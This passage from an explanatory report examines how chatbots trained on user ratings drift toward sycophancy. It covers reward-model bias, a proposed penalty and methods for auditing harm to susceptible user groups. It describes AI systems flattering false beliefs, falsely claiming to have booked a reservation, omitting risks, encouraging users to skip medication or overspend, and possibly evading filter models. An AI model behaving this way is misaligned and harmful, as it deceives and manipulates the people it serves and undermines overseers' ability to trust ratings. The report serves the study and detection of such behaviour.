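Agreement increases exactly when the last fraction is above 1. If optimization is weak, this means agreeing responses have a higher average reward than other responses.

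That difference in reward comes from the annotators. Shapira and colleagues consider all pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects. If P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response, the bias is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over those pairs

When the Bradley–Terry model fits the annotators' preferences, agreeing responses get a higher average reward if and only if B is above zero.

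In an example with invented numbers, annotators prefer the agreeing response 62% of the time in every such pair, so B and the reward gap are both 0.49. With this same bias, a model that originally agreed with the false belief 20% of the time will agree 29% of the time at β = 1, 64% at β = 4 and 93% at β = 8.

B can be negative even when annotators prefer the agreeing response in most pairs, because one response they find very objectionable can outweigh many mildly flattering ones. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, B is (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09. The average reward can also mislead when training strongly optimizes for reward, because a few agreeing responses with very high rewards may come to dominate.

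To test whether actual reward models have this bias, the researchers took quiz questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement as the number of responses grew, while on the rest it reduced agreement. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall therefore depends on the mixture of questions it gets.

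Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1 / β) × ln(average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing responses / average for correcting responses), or zero if this is negative

In the example, a penalty of 0.49 returns the rate of agreement to 20%. The paper proves that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops agreement from rising, but its authors did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a system chose the best of several responses.

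The penalty leaves the original 20% in place, and it requires a program that can still recognise agreement reliably after training has pushed the model to evade it. It also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. That is feasible for quiz questions, but a man asking whether to leave his wife may want the chatbot to take his side without holding any false belief.

The researchers also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response, because people will tend to prefer answers that repeat their own mistakes. If they are right, training on users' thumbs up and thumbs down is more likely to produce flattery than training on comparisons by independent annotators.

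### Flattering, misleading and changing people

A chatbot can gain a better rating by flattering a view the user already holds, by misleading her about what it has done or what will happen, or by changing what she wants. An auditor needs different evidence for each:

| How it gets the rating | Where it has appeared | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering an existing view | The politics and therapy conversations, the GPT-4o update, the public reward models | Ask the same question with the opposite view stated |
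| Misleading the rater | False booking claims and omitted risks | Check replies against the tool's records and known facts |
| Changing lasting preferences | Not shown in any of these | Compare users' wants with a control group's, months later |

The advice conversations come closest to changing preferences, since the user goes from being unsure about skipping medication to skipping it. But a decision can change without any lasting change in what someone wants, and the experiment can't check for a lasting change because a simulated user exists only during the conversation. Partly for this reason, Williams and colleagues chose the term "feedback gaming" over the older "feedback tampering", which they thought suited deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in someone's values.

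OpenAI described how the model behaved but didn't report whether it changed anyone. In the four-week companion trial described earlier, the researchers did measure changes in people, but they set the chatbot's manner themselves and didn't train it on those people's ratings. None of these studies followed the whole process, in which a model trained on users' ratings learns to change those users and the changes last.

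### Checking small groups separately

An overall rate of harm can hide what happens to a small group. In this invented example, a company trains a chatbot on user ratings and adds safety data:

| Users | Share of users | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 2% | 1% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 98% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The overall rate after training is 0.02 × 50% = 1%, the same as before. User ratings would look slightly better. If susceptible users raise their ratings from 6 to 9 and nobody else changes theirs, the average rises by 0.06.

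A random sample of 100 conversations would contain no harmful ones about 37% of the time, while a sample of 100 conversations with susceptible users would contain about 50. The company would need about 5,000 randomly sampled conversations to get 100 with susceptible users, so it should sample small groups deliberately. Even then, if it found no harm in 100 conversations, the true rate in that group could still be up to about 3%.

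The company first has to know who is susceptible. It can write pairs of user profiles, like the two Mateos, that differ only in how dependent the user is, and send the model the same message from both. Running the same pairs through the model from before training shows whether training caused any difference in the replies. The pairs should include conversations of several turns, because a chatbot can identify susceptible users as it talks to them. A good therapist also adapts to the patient, so different replies aren't always a sign of gaming, and someone has to judge whether each reply serves the person who receives it.

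Pairs of profiles can only test cues that the auditor thinks of, and few auditors would think of a favourite colour. The company should therefore also search its real conversations for groups of users who give high ratings to replies that uninvolved judges rate badly. This might reveal a susceptible group without anyone guessing what its members have in common.

### Judges and later ratings

The judges should assess the same conversations that users rated, without seeing the ratings. They should not be the models that filtered the training data, because the chatbot may have learned to get past those models. They also need to see what the user couldn't, such as the error from the booking tool.

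How much judges should be told about the user is less clear. In Williams and colleagues' follow-up experiments, a model judge didn't count encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful unless it was told that the user was gullible. The researchers estimated that without this information the measured rate of harm could not exceed about 85%. But a judge who is told that a user is gullible may mistake ordinary kindness for harm. Judging a sample of conversations both with and without this information would show how much it affects the verdicts.

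False alarms are a further reason to check small groups separately. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of all replies are harmful, only about 31% of the flagged replies are actually harmful. In a group where half the replies are harmful, about 98% of the flagged replies are. People should review a sample of the flagged conversations, along with some that the judge passed, to estimate both kinds of error.

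Asking users for another rating later can reveal harm that they couldn't see at the time. If a chatbot falsely tells a user that it has booked her a table, she will rate it highly on Monday and badly on Friday, when she arrives and finds no reservation. The right delay depends on the product. A few days after the reservation is enough to judge a booking, but advice about drinking or a marriage may take months to judge.

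Later ratings have two weaknesses. The users who fared worst may have left, so the company should count how many people in each group fail to answer and try to find out why. And if the chatbot has changed what someone wants, she may still approve of its advice a year later. To detect such changes, the company can run a randomised trial like those described earlier, comparing the chatbot with a version trained without user ratings. It should test only versions that have already passed the tests with invented profiles, because it would be wrong to expose vulnerable people to a chatbot the company suspects of targeting them.

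Outside auditors can test any chatbot with the paired profiles if it lets them supply notes about the user. They can't search for unexpected groups without the company's conversations and ratings, which contain some of the most private things people write. A company could let auditors run the search on its own computers and take away only the rates for each group, as long as the groups are too large for anyone in them to be identified.
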